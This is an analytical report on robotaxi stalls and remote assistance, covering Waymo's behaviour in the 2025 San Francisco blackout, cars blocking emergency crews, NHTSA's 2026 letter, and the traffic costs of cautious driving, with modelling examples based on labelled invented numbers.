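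Robotaxis had stalled in San Francisco several times by 2023. In June 2022, a group of Cruise robotaxis blocked a street for about two hours until employees moved them. In August 2023, about ten more stopped in the North Beach neighborhood, and Cruise blamed a music festival that had overloaded the cellular network. According to Tech Newsday's *Waymo suspends San Francisco robotaxi service after power outage*, the city's transportation and fire departments also reported unexpected stops that blocked traffic and may have delayed emergency crews. These episodes typically involved a handful of cars, so a company could send someone to each car.

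### What remote assistants can and cannot do

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. Waymo gave both numbers in a letter but withheld the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. Around half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

The system sends each request to a free assistant with the right certification, who answers it and returns to the pool. Assistants do not watch over particular cars. The simplest task is checking whether a car is empty or clean, and a harder one is suggesting a path around an obstacle. The ADS can reject the suggestion. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing.

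Waymo's remote assistants cannot steer a stalled car out of an intersection. The company has built a tool that prompts a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a high-speed road at 2 mph, but as of February had used it only in training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, as the comparison below shows. The delays in the comparison come from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) and cover one-way transmission only.

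| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Network delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the shoulder tool | 150 from US centers, 250 from the Philippines |
| Tesla | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | 333 at worst |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140, or 500 at worst |
| Nuro | No | 200 |
| Motional | No | 300 from the car, 80 to the car |
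| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |

Senator Markey's office considers the longer delays a safety risk. A quarter of a second could be dangerous in remote driving, but it hardly matters when a car is stopped at an intersection. The time until a person picks up the request is more important there. Markey asked for the average and worst-case times. Waymo replied that its average, including the assistant's review, was "a matter of seconds", but gave no worst case, although its cars had waited for minutes two months earlier. None of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles need help.

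Answering faster can also lead to mistakes, because an assistant with a long queue has less time to look carefully. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The ADS did not catch the mistake.

### December 20, 2025

A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission gives the most detailed account of what the robotaxis did.

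Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks remote assistance to confirm that it can enter the intersection, and waits for the answer. This caused no notable problems for the first few hours. Around 3 p.m., the outage reached Waymo's own facilities, and the company began to bring some cars back to its depot.

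Requests began to rise far above normal at about 5 p.m. The sun was setting, which may have made the unlit intersections harder to interpret, and traffic was already disorderly. Answers took longer, so more cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to depots. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still out.

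San Francisco's emergency managers could not get through to Waymo. Their department called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, the department's director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told a Board of Supervisors hearing on March 2, 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie tried Waymo's executives instead and reached one almost immediately. State law now requires companies to answer calls to such hotlines within 30 seconds.

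At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to a summary of the hearing by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The summary says these obstructions delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Carroll complained that her colleagues had become "default roadside assistance". Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy fire chief, said remote staff sometimes cannot move a car even when firefighters get through to them, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

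### Stops and vehicles

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops, an average of nearly two each, though some cars probably made several and others none. The number of stops is the most widely quoted figure from that night, but it is often misreported as a number of cars. KQED refers to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA also counts over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

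The state calls these "stoppage events", meaning stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that its count includes stops with other causes, such as a crowded merge or a stationary vehicle ahead, and that it can't always tell whether the car really needed help. So the number of true stalls was probably below 1,593. But the count also leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, even though a car that blocks an intersection for 90 seconds can hold up a lot of traffic.

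In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. So people had to resolve at most 63, which matches SFCTA's count of 63 manual retrievals. Waymo's spokesperson gave KQED slightly different figures, saying that the company's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of traffic. Under California's newer rules on immobilizations, only the retrievals would count, and about 1,530 stops would go unreported.

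Waymo stressed in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, that its cars had "successfully traversed" more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been roughly one for every four crossings. The true rate was lower, but Waymo has not published it. The 7,000 may include crossings that followed a long wait.

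At a state conference on January 9, a Waymo representative withheld the number of stops as a trade secret and acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later. In its filing, the company said emergency crews had moved two cars, but it still declined to speculate further about the crews' experience.

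### Competing explanations

Waymo says a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software had apparently not failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", saying that Waymo could not handle so many requests at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo's managers told the supervisors that they had waited to do so because their protocol was to get passengers to their destinations and because PG&E's forecasts of when the power would return had been too optimistic.

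Koopman is right about the staffing, but the design of the cars also contributed. According to Waymo's letter, a car that loses its connection can drive on and find a place to pull over, but according to the company's filing, a car with a pending request waits until someone handles it. Cars connected to overloaded staff therefore seem to have been worse off than cars with no connection. Waymo has not said whether its cars would stop waiting after a set time and clear the intersection.

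A few days after the outage, Smith listed other possible explanations. The outage might have cut off all wireless communication, but that doesn't fit the surge of requests that reached Waymo's staff. The cars might have rejected the advice they received, which Waymo has neither confirmed nor denied publicly. He also suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo later told the supervisors that it had created a kind of triage system, which suggests he was at least partly right.

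Police directed traffic at some intersections on the night of the blackout, and their hand signals may also have caused some of the stops. Waymo has not broken down its total by cause, but Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because they had trouble with intersections under manual control.

### How a help desk fills up

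If *a* requests arrive per minute and staff clear a smaller number, *s*, the backlog grows by *a* − *s* each minute. Waymo has not published either rate, so all the numbers in this example are invented.

For example, a desk with 20 assistants who take 30 seconds per request can handle 40 requests per minute, so *s* is 40. If it serves 800 cars and each asks for help once every 40 minutes on an ordinary day, 20 requests arrive per minute, so *a* is 20. The assistants are busy half the time on average, and cars get an answer within seconds.

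During a blackout, each car meets so many dark signals that it requests help once every eight minutes, so *a* is 100. The assistants still clear 40 requests per minute, so the backlog grows by 60 cars in the first minute. After that it grows more slowly, because a waiting car sends no new requests. With *B* cars waiting, requests arrive at (800 − *B*) / 8 per minute. The backlog levels off when the arrival rate falls to 40, at *B* = 480. By then 60 percent of the fleet is stationary, and each new request takes 480 / 40 = 12 minutes.

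| Change during the blackout (invented numbers) | Cars waiting | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 12 minutes |
| Twice as many assistants | 160 | 2 minutes |
| Each car asks half as often | 160 | 4 minutes |
| 500 of the 800 cars leave the streets | No lasting backlog | Under a minute |
| Cars stop asking about dark signals | No lasting backlog | Seconds |

The company would need more than 50 assistants to avoid a lasting backlog with staff alone, and about 40 of them would be idle on an ordinary day. No company is likely to pay for that permanently when it is cheaper to eliminate the requests or withdraw the cars.

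Withdrawing cars works best early, because a car stuck in a jam cannot drive to a depot. In the example, the backlog passes 400 cars in less than 15 minutes, while Waymo took about 55 minutes from the surge to the suspension. In its letter, Zoox describes a more cautious approach. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if the staff become overloaded. Zoox has not had to test this on the same scale, because its fleet is much smaller than Waymo's.

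A real desk's backlog could be smaller or larger than the example's. Waymo's assistants serve every city from one pool, so spare capacity elsewhere would have helped San Francisco. But a chaotic intersection probably takes longer than 30 seconds to assess. At a minute per request, the example's backlog rises to 640 cars and the wait to 32 minutes. Cars stuck behind other robotaxis may also send requests, which adds to *a* when the desk is already busiest.

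### What Waymo changed

Waymo focused on reducing the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which tells its cars why the signals are dark. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. In the invented example, these measures correspond to the last row of the table and to a quicker decision to withdraw cars.

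The company said it had improved its surge staffing and given its hotline staff more training. It would not tell the supervisors how many people it had added, and it did not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software. The hearing also touched on a partnership with companies such as DoorDash, a delivery service whose workers could help stalled cars on the spot.

Outside experts wanted proof that Waymo could handle a worse emergency. In an earthquake, blocked streets would matter far more, and cell towers could fail along with the traffic signals. An alert based on incoming requests would not help much if the requests could not get through. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman called the blackout "a shot across the bow", and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator,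 called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure.

### July 4, 2026

The next large breakdown in San Francisco happened while the traffic signals were working. More than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks, and when they left, robotaxis blocked intersections and trapped some people behind them for over three hours, according to Entrepreneur. More than 30 Waymos had become stuck in the show's only parking area, and shuttle buses were caught in the gridlock. Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the cars had struggled with growing crowds and traffic before the fireworks began, KQED reports.

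*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo blamed the stalls on congestion and unplanned road closures. Some cars that were working at the start of the evening drained their batteries while idling in the jam and needed a tow truck. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) also describes these cars blocking the road. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one of them caught fire.

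The December fixes were too specific to prevent this. Telling cars that a signal has no power removes one kind of question, but it doesn't help them get through a crowd or around a street that police have just closed. Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, so the robotaxis did not cause all of the delay, and no published figures show how much of it they caused. Waymo said it had handled other big events successfully, including World Cup matches.

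A storm caused another set of stalls that November. Several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and Waymo then paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Stopping was probably right for each car, since driving into deep water would have been worse. But Waymo again suspended service only after its cars had blocked the road.

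### The stoppage in Wuhan

The closest parallel outside the United States is the failure of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxi service in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 vehicles had stopped (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure and reported no injuries.

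Fewer cars stopped in Wuhan than in San Francisco, but some stopped in much more dangerous places. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars standing in the middle lanes of ring roads with hazard lights on and traffic passing on both sides. One passenger spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while trucks sped past. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that a video he provided showed the car's emergency line repeatedly disconnecting his calls.

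"System failure" could mean a fault in the cars, in Baidu's servers or in the connection between them, so the cause is much less clear than in San Francisco. The cars seem to have shared a weakness, since 100 cars with separate faults would not all have stopped on the same evening. Extra remote assistants would probably not have helped if the cars could not move. An onboard fallback that could bring each car to the side of the road without the shared system would have helped. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses after the failure and prevented companies from adding cars to their fleets.

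## Obstruction of ambulances, fire crews and police

A stalled robotaxi can do the most harm when it blocks an ambulance or fire engine. This happened during the San Francisco blackout, but robotaxis have also blocked emergency crews when traffic signals were working and only one car was stalled.

### Stopping in the way and driving in

Officials and reporters tend to use "interference" with first responders (police, firefighters and ambulance crews) to describe two nearly opposite failures. In the first, which is usually overcaution, the ADS stops because it encounters something it cannot resolve, and the responders can't get past. In the second, the ADS fails to recognize a police line, a fire hose or a row of flares, and drives into the area where crews are working.

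Engineers can prevent intrusions by making cars stop sooner whenever they detect flashing lights, but more cars will then stop in front of fire engines. Only better recognition of what the responders need reduces both problems.

Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department said in ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) that fire engines have ended up nose to nose with a Waymo that detects the siren and stops. Pulling over for a siren works well on a wide street, but on a street with one usable lane the car needs to back up or continue to the next corner. Planning software that discards any path that breaks a traffic rule may find no way to do that. Elias said crews drive around the car if there is room. They can also scan a QR code on it to report the problem, but this works only some of the time.

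Some incidents probably combine both failures. For example, a car may drive past the cones at a fire and then stop among the hoses, but a brief report may mention only one of these errors.

### San Francisco's incident log

The most detailed early record is *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), the city's presentation at a California Public Utilities Commission hearing on August 7, 2023. It reported that the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference so far that year, and sorted them into five kinds. In two, stopped vehicles obstructed crews on their way to an emergency or the entrance to a fire station. The other three involved driving: contact or near misses with staff or equipment, intrusion into fire operations, and unpredictable movement near a scene.

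The city had received almost 600 reports of incidents of all kinds since driverless service began, and believed these were a fraction of the total. Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars had stopped unexpectedly or impeded responders. City records showed incidents lasting from minutes to hours.

Much of the testimony was about communication. A firefighter can usually get a human driver to move with eye contact and a gesture, but a request to move a robotaxi may go through a customer service line and a remote adviser. A police officer directing traffic can't safely leave an intersection to talk to a remote adviser about one car. When Nicholson and colleagues reviewed sample incidents with the two companies, both attributed some of the trouble to errors by remote advisers.

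Waymo told the hearing that it had trained 2,500 first responders, more than 900 of them in San Francisco. The city replied that separate training for each company was a burden and did not address the current problems. It wanted cars that could recognize caution tape, cones and wires, and companies that could quickly set up exclusion zones around emergencies. Those changes would mainly keep cars out of emergency scenes and would do little for a fire engine stuck behind a car that had already stopped. The city wanted cars in that situation to obey officers' directions at once.

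The commission let both companies expand anyway. On August 14, a week after the hearing, two Cruise cars stopped in the two right-hand lanes of a four-lane, one-way street where a vehicle had hit a pedestrian. The fire department reported that the cars delayed the ambulance carrying the patient, who later died, and that the delay contributed to the poor outcome. Cruise said that one car had left promptly and that traffic, including another ambulance, was passing to the right of the car that remained. It also said that the patient's ambulance left as soon as the crew had loaded the patient. Neither account establishes that the patient would have survived if the ambulance had left sooner.

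### Redwood City, Austin and Dallas

In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck near an active grass fire outside Redwood City, south of San Francisco, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to a press release from Senator Dave Cortese's office, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. The release promotes a bill and mistakenly reports the number of stops during the blackout as the number of cars, so its figures warrant some caution. It mentions no injury or delay to firefighters.

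The best-documented blockage happened in Austin early on March 1, 2026, after a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in the nightlife district. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reconstructs it from a bystander's video. A Waymo that had come to pick up a passenger tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road in front of an ambulance. A police officer reached the car about 30 seconds into the video and scanned its QR code to contact Waymo. He got in about 30 seconds later, then took nearly a minute to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes.

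The ambulance took another route. A spokesperson for the local ambulance service told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the blockage had no significant impact on patient care. This is the best available evidence on harm, though it would help to know how much time the detour added.

The Austin procedure worked more or less as designed. The officer followed Waymo's guide for responders, the QR code worked, and Waymo's staff answered. Two minutes may be about as fast as this method can be, and the procedure still took an officer away from a mass shooting. Waymo's remote staff could not have driven the car away.

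Waymo had launched in Dallas the week before the Austin shooting, and the city's emergency officials were still working out how to deal with driverless cars. In late May, after a fatal natural gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews. Body camera video shows a county deputy constable driving it away (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Shepardson) describes the fire trucks' route as only partly blocked. If so, the trucks may have been able to get past. It is unclear how long the car stood there, and these accounts don't link any of the deaths to it.

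TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports that a TechCrunch investigation found at least six incidents up to March 2026 in which responders had to take control of Waymo cars during emergencies. A Nashville officer moved a Waymo that was blocking a downtown intersection, though apparently not during an emergency. Even when nobody is stuck behind the car, moving it takes a trained person away from other work. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said crews arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people" for such tasks (TTNews, 2026).

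Robotaxis also take up responders' time when passengers fall asleep. OECD's *Sleeping Robotaxi Passengers Trigger Emergency Responses and Strain First Responders* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, counts nearly 100 emergency welfare checks in Austin on passengers who were asleep or unresponsive. These calls do not obstruct anyone, but they also result from a cautious rule, because a taxi driver would usually try to wake the passenger before calling an ambulance.

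### Cars that did not stop

The clearest injury in these cases occurred in August 2023, when a moving driverless Cruise car and a fire truck collided in San Francisco and one passenger went to the hospital. Shepardson also mentions a video that reportedly shows a Waymo driving through an active police scene.

In November 2026, police in San Francisco were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back, when a Waymo tried to get around them. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a video of the incident. An overcautious car would have stayed behind the police, which was the right thing to do in this case.

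Four months earlier, Elias had complained about Waymos that stopped for sirens when they should have cleared the way. Waymo's cars therefore seem too cautious around some emergency vehicles and not cautious enough around others. Making them more or less cautious overall would not fix this, because the ADS has to determine whether the responders want it to stop, move or stay away.

### The July 2026 letter

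On July 8, 2026, Morrison wrote in an open letter to the developers of driverless systems that NHTSA (2026) had identified a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. He listed cases of cars driving directly into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to recognize or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

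Only the second item is clearly about cars stopping in the way. The first is about the opposite failure, and the third could lead to either. Morrison did not separate them or say which was more common. A developer could therefore respond to the letter by making its cars stop more readily near flashing lights, which might make things worse for ambulances.

He called the inability to handle such situations a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. He also rejected the industry's habit of describing them as edge cases, writing that emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme". He is right about emergencies as a category, because a large fleet in a big city will encounter emergency crews every day, though each scene has its own arrangement of hoses, cones and vehicles.

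In the letter, NHTSA told companies to focus their resources on the problem immediately. The agency also said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter did not name any company, describe a specific incident or give a count of incidents. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the letter as a call to action rather than a binding rule, with no performance standard for developers to meet. Morrison warned that NHTSA would keep using its enforcement powers, but the agency had not opened a formal investigation into the issue by mid-July, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

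Waymo declined to comment to Axios, but according to Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*, a company spokesperson said that its cars encounter active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California alone and respond appropriately in the overwhelming majority of cases. The number of encounters supports Morrison's point about edge cases. Waymo also pointed to its training of more than 35,000 responders, which mostly teaches them to deal with the cars.

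The developers' proposals from the July meetings do not appear to be public. On July 30, NHTSA announced that it would update its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017 and invited comments on remote assistance, interactions with emergency responders and what should happen after a crash. Fischer also describes a bill in Congress that would turn much of the letter into enforceable duties.

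### Incidents without a denominator

Judging how serious the problem is requires knowing how often robotaxis block responders per mile or per emergency call, and how that compares with human drivers. The public record mostly has counts of incidents, without the totals needed to calculate rates. Even the counts are uneven, because a 20-second blockage on a residential street probably goes unreported, while video of a two-minute blockage at a mass shooting is seen around the country.

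Even if all 50 reports in San Francisco's 2023 log had come from Engine 3, the busiest fire engine in the country, robotaxis would have interfered with fewer than 1 in 100 of its calls. Engine 3 answered about 9,100 calls a year, or roughly 5,500 between New Year and the hearing. The rate for the whole department must have been much lower. However, the log includes only incidents that an officer took the time to report, and the fleets were much smaller then.

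The log also doesn't show whether interference fell or rose as the fleet grew. In July 2026, Elias said the department had 31 internal reports. A running total would include the 50 from 2023, so the 31 must cover a shorter period or a narrower type of event.

Austin's figures have similar problems. The city recorded 230 issues with self-driving cars from 2023 to March 2026, but that total mixes blocked traffic with collisions, near misses and cars that ignored police officers. Crash counts also differ by source. For 2024, the city recorded two crashes involving a self-driving car, while The Texas Tribune found "fewer than two dozen" in federal data. Travis County had 15,872 crashes in total that year, but robotaxis drove only a small share of the county's miles, so the raw counts don't show whether they crashed less often per mile.

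Waymo's figure of 50,000 weekly encounters in California is the closest available denominator for a failure rate. If its cars responded properly 99.9 percent of the time, they would still fail 50 times a week, or 2,600 times a year. At 99.99 percent, they would fail 260 times a year. The known cases are far fewer than 2,600, so either the cars do better than 99.9 percent or most failures are brief and go unrecorded. Waymo has not released a success rate, and it is unclear what counts as an encounter. If the total includes every police car that passes in the opposite direction, most encounters require no response from the robotaxi, and a high success rate would be easy to achieve.

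In December 2024, Waymo announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had reviewed its First Responder Program and found it in line with industry best practices (Waymo, 2024). The program educates and works with responders, so the review is weak evidence of how often Waymo's cars get in their way.

Human drivers also fail to yield, and California fines them $490 for it. But a count of how often they block ambulances is hard to find, and without one nobody can say whether robotaxis do so more or less often. Even if robotaxis block crews less often, they could cause more delay in total because each blockage may last longer. A confused human driver usually moves within seconds when a firefighter shouts or bangs on the window, whereas the Austin officer needed about a minute and a half to move a robotaxi, even though everything worked as intended.

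Cameras and location data from a sample of ambulances and fire engines could show whether vehicles driven by an ADS delay crews more than those driven by people. Researchers would count every vehicle that held up a crew, record whether a person or an ADS was driving, and measure the delay, then adjust for how many of each were on the road. California's new reports on immobilizations will help less because they leave out cars that eventually move off by themselves.

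### What a minute costs

The effect of delay on deaths is easiest to estimate for cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Live in the Future cites the American Heart Association's figure that survival outside a hospital falls by 7 to 10 percent for each minute of delay in defibrillation, the electric shock that can restart a normal rhythm.

If the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 percentage points per minute, a patient who starts at 50 percent would have a 40 to 43 percent chance after one more minute and a 20 to 29 percent chance after three. If each minute instead removes 7 to 10 percent of the remaining chance, the patient would have a 36 to 40 percent chance after three minutes. In either case, a blockage as long as the one in Austin could affect whether a patient survives.

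A blocked ambulance does not always do a patient this much harm. A fire engine with a defibrillator may arrive first by another street, and a bystander who starts chest compressions slows the decline. The figure also does not apply to the best-known cases. The Austin victims had gunshot wounds, and the patient in the disputed Cruise case was a pedestrian with traumatic injuries who was already in the care of an ambulance crew. Such patients often need surgery quickly, but no equally simple rule gives the harm from each minute of delay.

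Average delays can understate the harm. If robotaxis block 10 of every 1,000 ambulance trips for three minutes each, the average delay across all the trips is only 1.8 seconds. Several of the ten delayed patients may have a broken wrist or a fever, but if one is in cardiac arrest, that person's chance of survival may fall by 21 to 30 percentage points.

Fires do damage faster the longer they burn. San Francisco's fire department told the 2023 hearing that a fire can double in size in one minute. The table compares two invented sets of ten emergencies with the same average delay. It assumes that survival falls by 8 percentage points per minute from a high enough starting point, and that every fire keeps doubling each minute.

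| | All ten crews delayed by 30 seconds | One crew delayed by 5 minutes, nine not delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Ten cardiac arrests: expected extra deaths | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ten fires: extra area burning when crews arrive, in units of one undelayed fire | 4.1 | 31 |

The total harm from the cardiac arrests is the same however the delay is distributed, but for the fires, one long delay does more than seven times as much damage as ten short ones. Real fires stop doubling when they run out of fuel or space, but a city that tracked only its average response time could still miss most of the damage in the first few minutes.

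The delays may also be more likely in the worst emergencies. A mass shooting or an explosion draws dozens of emergency vehicles, closes streets without warning and fills them with pedestrians. Those conditions make an ADS more likely to stop and leave crews fewer ways around it.

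## What cautious driving and blocked lanes cost other traffic

Ambulances and fire engines are a tiny part of the traffic that robotaxis hold up. A cautious car delays other traffic on every trip by taking up more road, because it keeps larger gaps, starts more slowly and hesitates before merging. This delay grows with the number of cautious cars. A stalled car blocks a whole lane, usually for a few minutes, and the delay it causes depends mostly on how long the stall lasts.

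### Gaps and lane capacity

Headway is the time between the front of one car passing a point and the front of the next car passing it. If the average headway is *h* seconds, a lane can carry at most 3,600 / *h* vehicles per hour, or 1,800 when the average headway is 2 seconds.

The table shows what happens when automated cars replace some of these drivers. The headways of 1.5 and 2.5 seconds are invented examples of assertive and moderately cautious cars. The 8.5-second headway comes from *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), which tested the open-source driving software Autoware in 120 runs behind another car. Autoware never hit the car ahead, but it always cruised at least 5.5 seconds behind it, and the median of its closest headways was 8.5 seconds.

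| Share of automated cars | Headway 1.5 s | Headway 2.5 s | Headway 8.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,800 per hour | 1,800 per hour | 1,800 per hour |
| 10% | 1,846 | 1,756 | 1,358 |
| 50% | 2,057 | 1,600 | 686 |
| 100% | 2,400 | 1,440 | 424 |

When automated vehicles make up 10 percent of traffic, moderate caution reduces the lane's capacity by 2.4 percent, which few drivers would notice. Robotaxis are probably well below that share even in San Francisco, so the steady loss of capacity they cause is likely too small to measure on most streets. Lost capacity doesn't delay other drivers when the road is half empty.

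The driver behind a cautious car can make up some of the lost space by following more closely. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, fitted a standard car-following model to more than 10 million four-second recordings. The average desired time gap was 1.99 seconds for an automated car behind a human driver, 1.35 seconds for a human behind a human, and 1.01 seconds for a human behind an automated car. A single automated car in human traffic would therefore add 0.64 seconds to the gap in front of it, and the driver behind would recover 0.34 seconds. Some of these differences may come from the roads, since the recordings were made in different places.

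*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reviews other studies that found people follow automated cars more closely and accept smaller gaps around them. These shorter gaps recover road capacity but make unnecessary braking more dangerous.

### Slow starts and hesitant merges

Slow starts matter most at traffic lights. If a light is green for 30 seconds and cars leave 2 seconds apart, 15 get through. A robotaxi at the front that starts 4 seconds late cuts this to 13, and two drivers have to wait through another red light.

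The few independent measurements suggest that Waymo's cars do not start this slowly. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses helicopter video of driverless robotaxis, filmed in Phoenix in January 2023. At green lights, the robotaxis followed the car ahead by about 2 seconds. The paper cites Lin and Thomas (2005), who measured an average of 2.31 seconds for the second car in a queue of human drivers and 1.86 seconds for the sixth. The robotaxis were about as quick as people, but the sample contains only seven starts and the software is now almost four years old.

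Merging is more sensitive to caution. Suppose cars pass a side street at random at a rate of *q* per second, and a robotaxi pulls out only into a gap of at least *τ* seconds. Its average wait is

(e^(*qτ*) − *qτ* − 1) / *q*.

| Gap the robotaxi requires | Average wait, 600 cars per hour | Average wait, 1,200 cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 4.3 seconds | 13 seconds |
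| 8 seconds | 8.8 seconds | 32 seconds |

In the busier traffic, doubling the required gap makes the wait seven times as long, and anyone behind the robotaxi waits too. Real waits are probably shorter because other drivers sometimes slow down to let a car in. Published measurements of how long robotaxis wait to merge are hard to find, and the model by Lyu and colleagues excludes merging and lane changes.

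### Why simulations disagree

In simulations of mixed traffic, the effects of automated cars range from large gains to moderate losses, mainly because researchers assume different gaps between cars. *MIXSim* (2026) simulates automated cars that communicate with each other and keep shorter time gaps than human drivers. Without these cars, the queue at a junction took 20.42 minutes to clear after new traffic stopped arriving. When they made up at least half of the traffic, it took 3.58 minutes or less.

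The improvement follows from the assumed gap. It is so large because the leftover queue depends on the difference between arrivals and capacity, and a small rise in capacity can shrink that difference a lot. The result provides little evidence about robotaxis that keep longer gaps than people do.

Communication doesn't guarantee higher throughput. In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025), the simulated intersection handled between 55.6 and 56.25 vehicles per minute whatever the share of connected automated cars. Throughput was 0.4 percent higher when all cars were connected and automated than when none were, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. The intersection seems to have been close to its limit already.

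The share of automated cars also affects capacity. Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, set the automated cars' headway to 1.5 seconds and found limited capacity gains until nearly all the cars were automated. Arithmetic explains part of this, since in the 1.5-second column of the table above, converting half of the cars brings only 43 percent of the full gain.

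Automated cars can reduce road capacity instead of increasing it if human drivers cut in front of them more readily. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) simulates drivers who cut in front of cooperative automated cars when the gap is 12 meters, but wait for 23 meters in front of another human. With equal numbers of automated and human-driven cars, capacity fell from about 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles per hour, or 7 percent. It exceeded the all-human level only when more than 85 percent of the cars were automated.

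Lyu and colleagues assumed no communication and took the gaps from recordings of real cars. In their model, automated cars kept longer headways than human drivers at 10 meters per second (22 mph), so a lane carried fewer vehicles. At 45 and 67 mph, their headways were shorter and the lane carried more. But congested traffic is slow, and all-automated traffic had the lowest flow once the simulated road became congested. The 22 mph result is the relevant one for robotaxis on downtown streets.

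These recordings are not a sample of 2026 robotaxis. Some come from ordinary cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead while a human drives. Some of the high-speed recordings come from highways, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the shorter headways.

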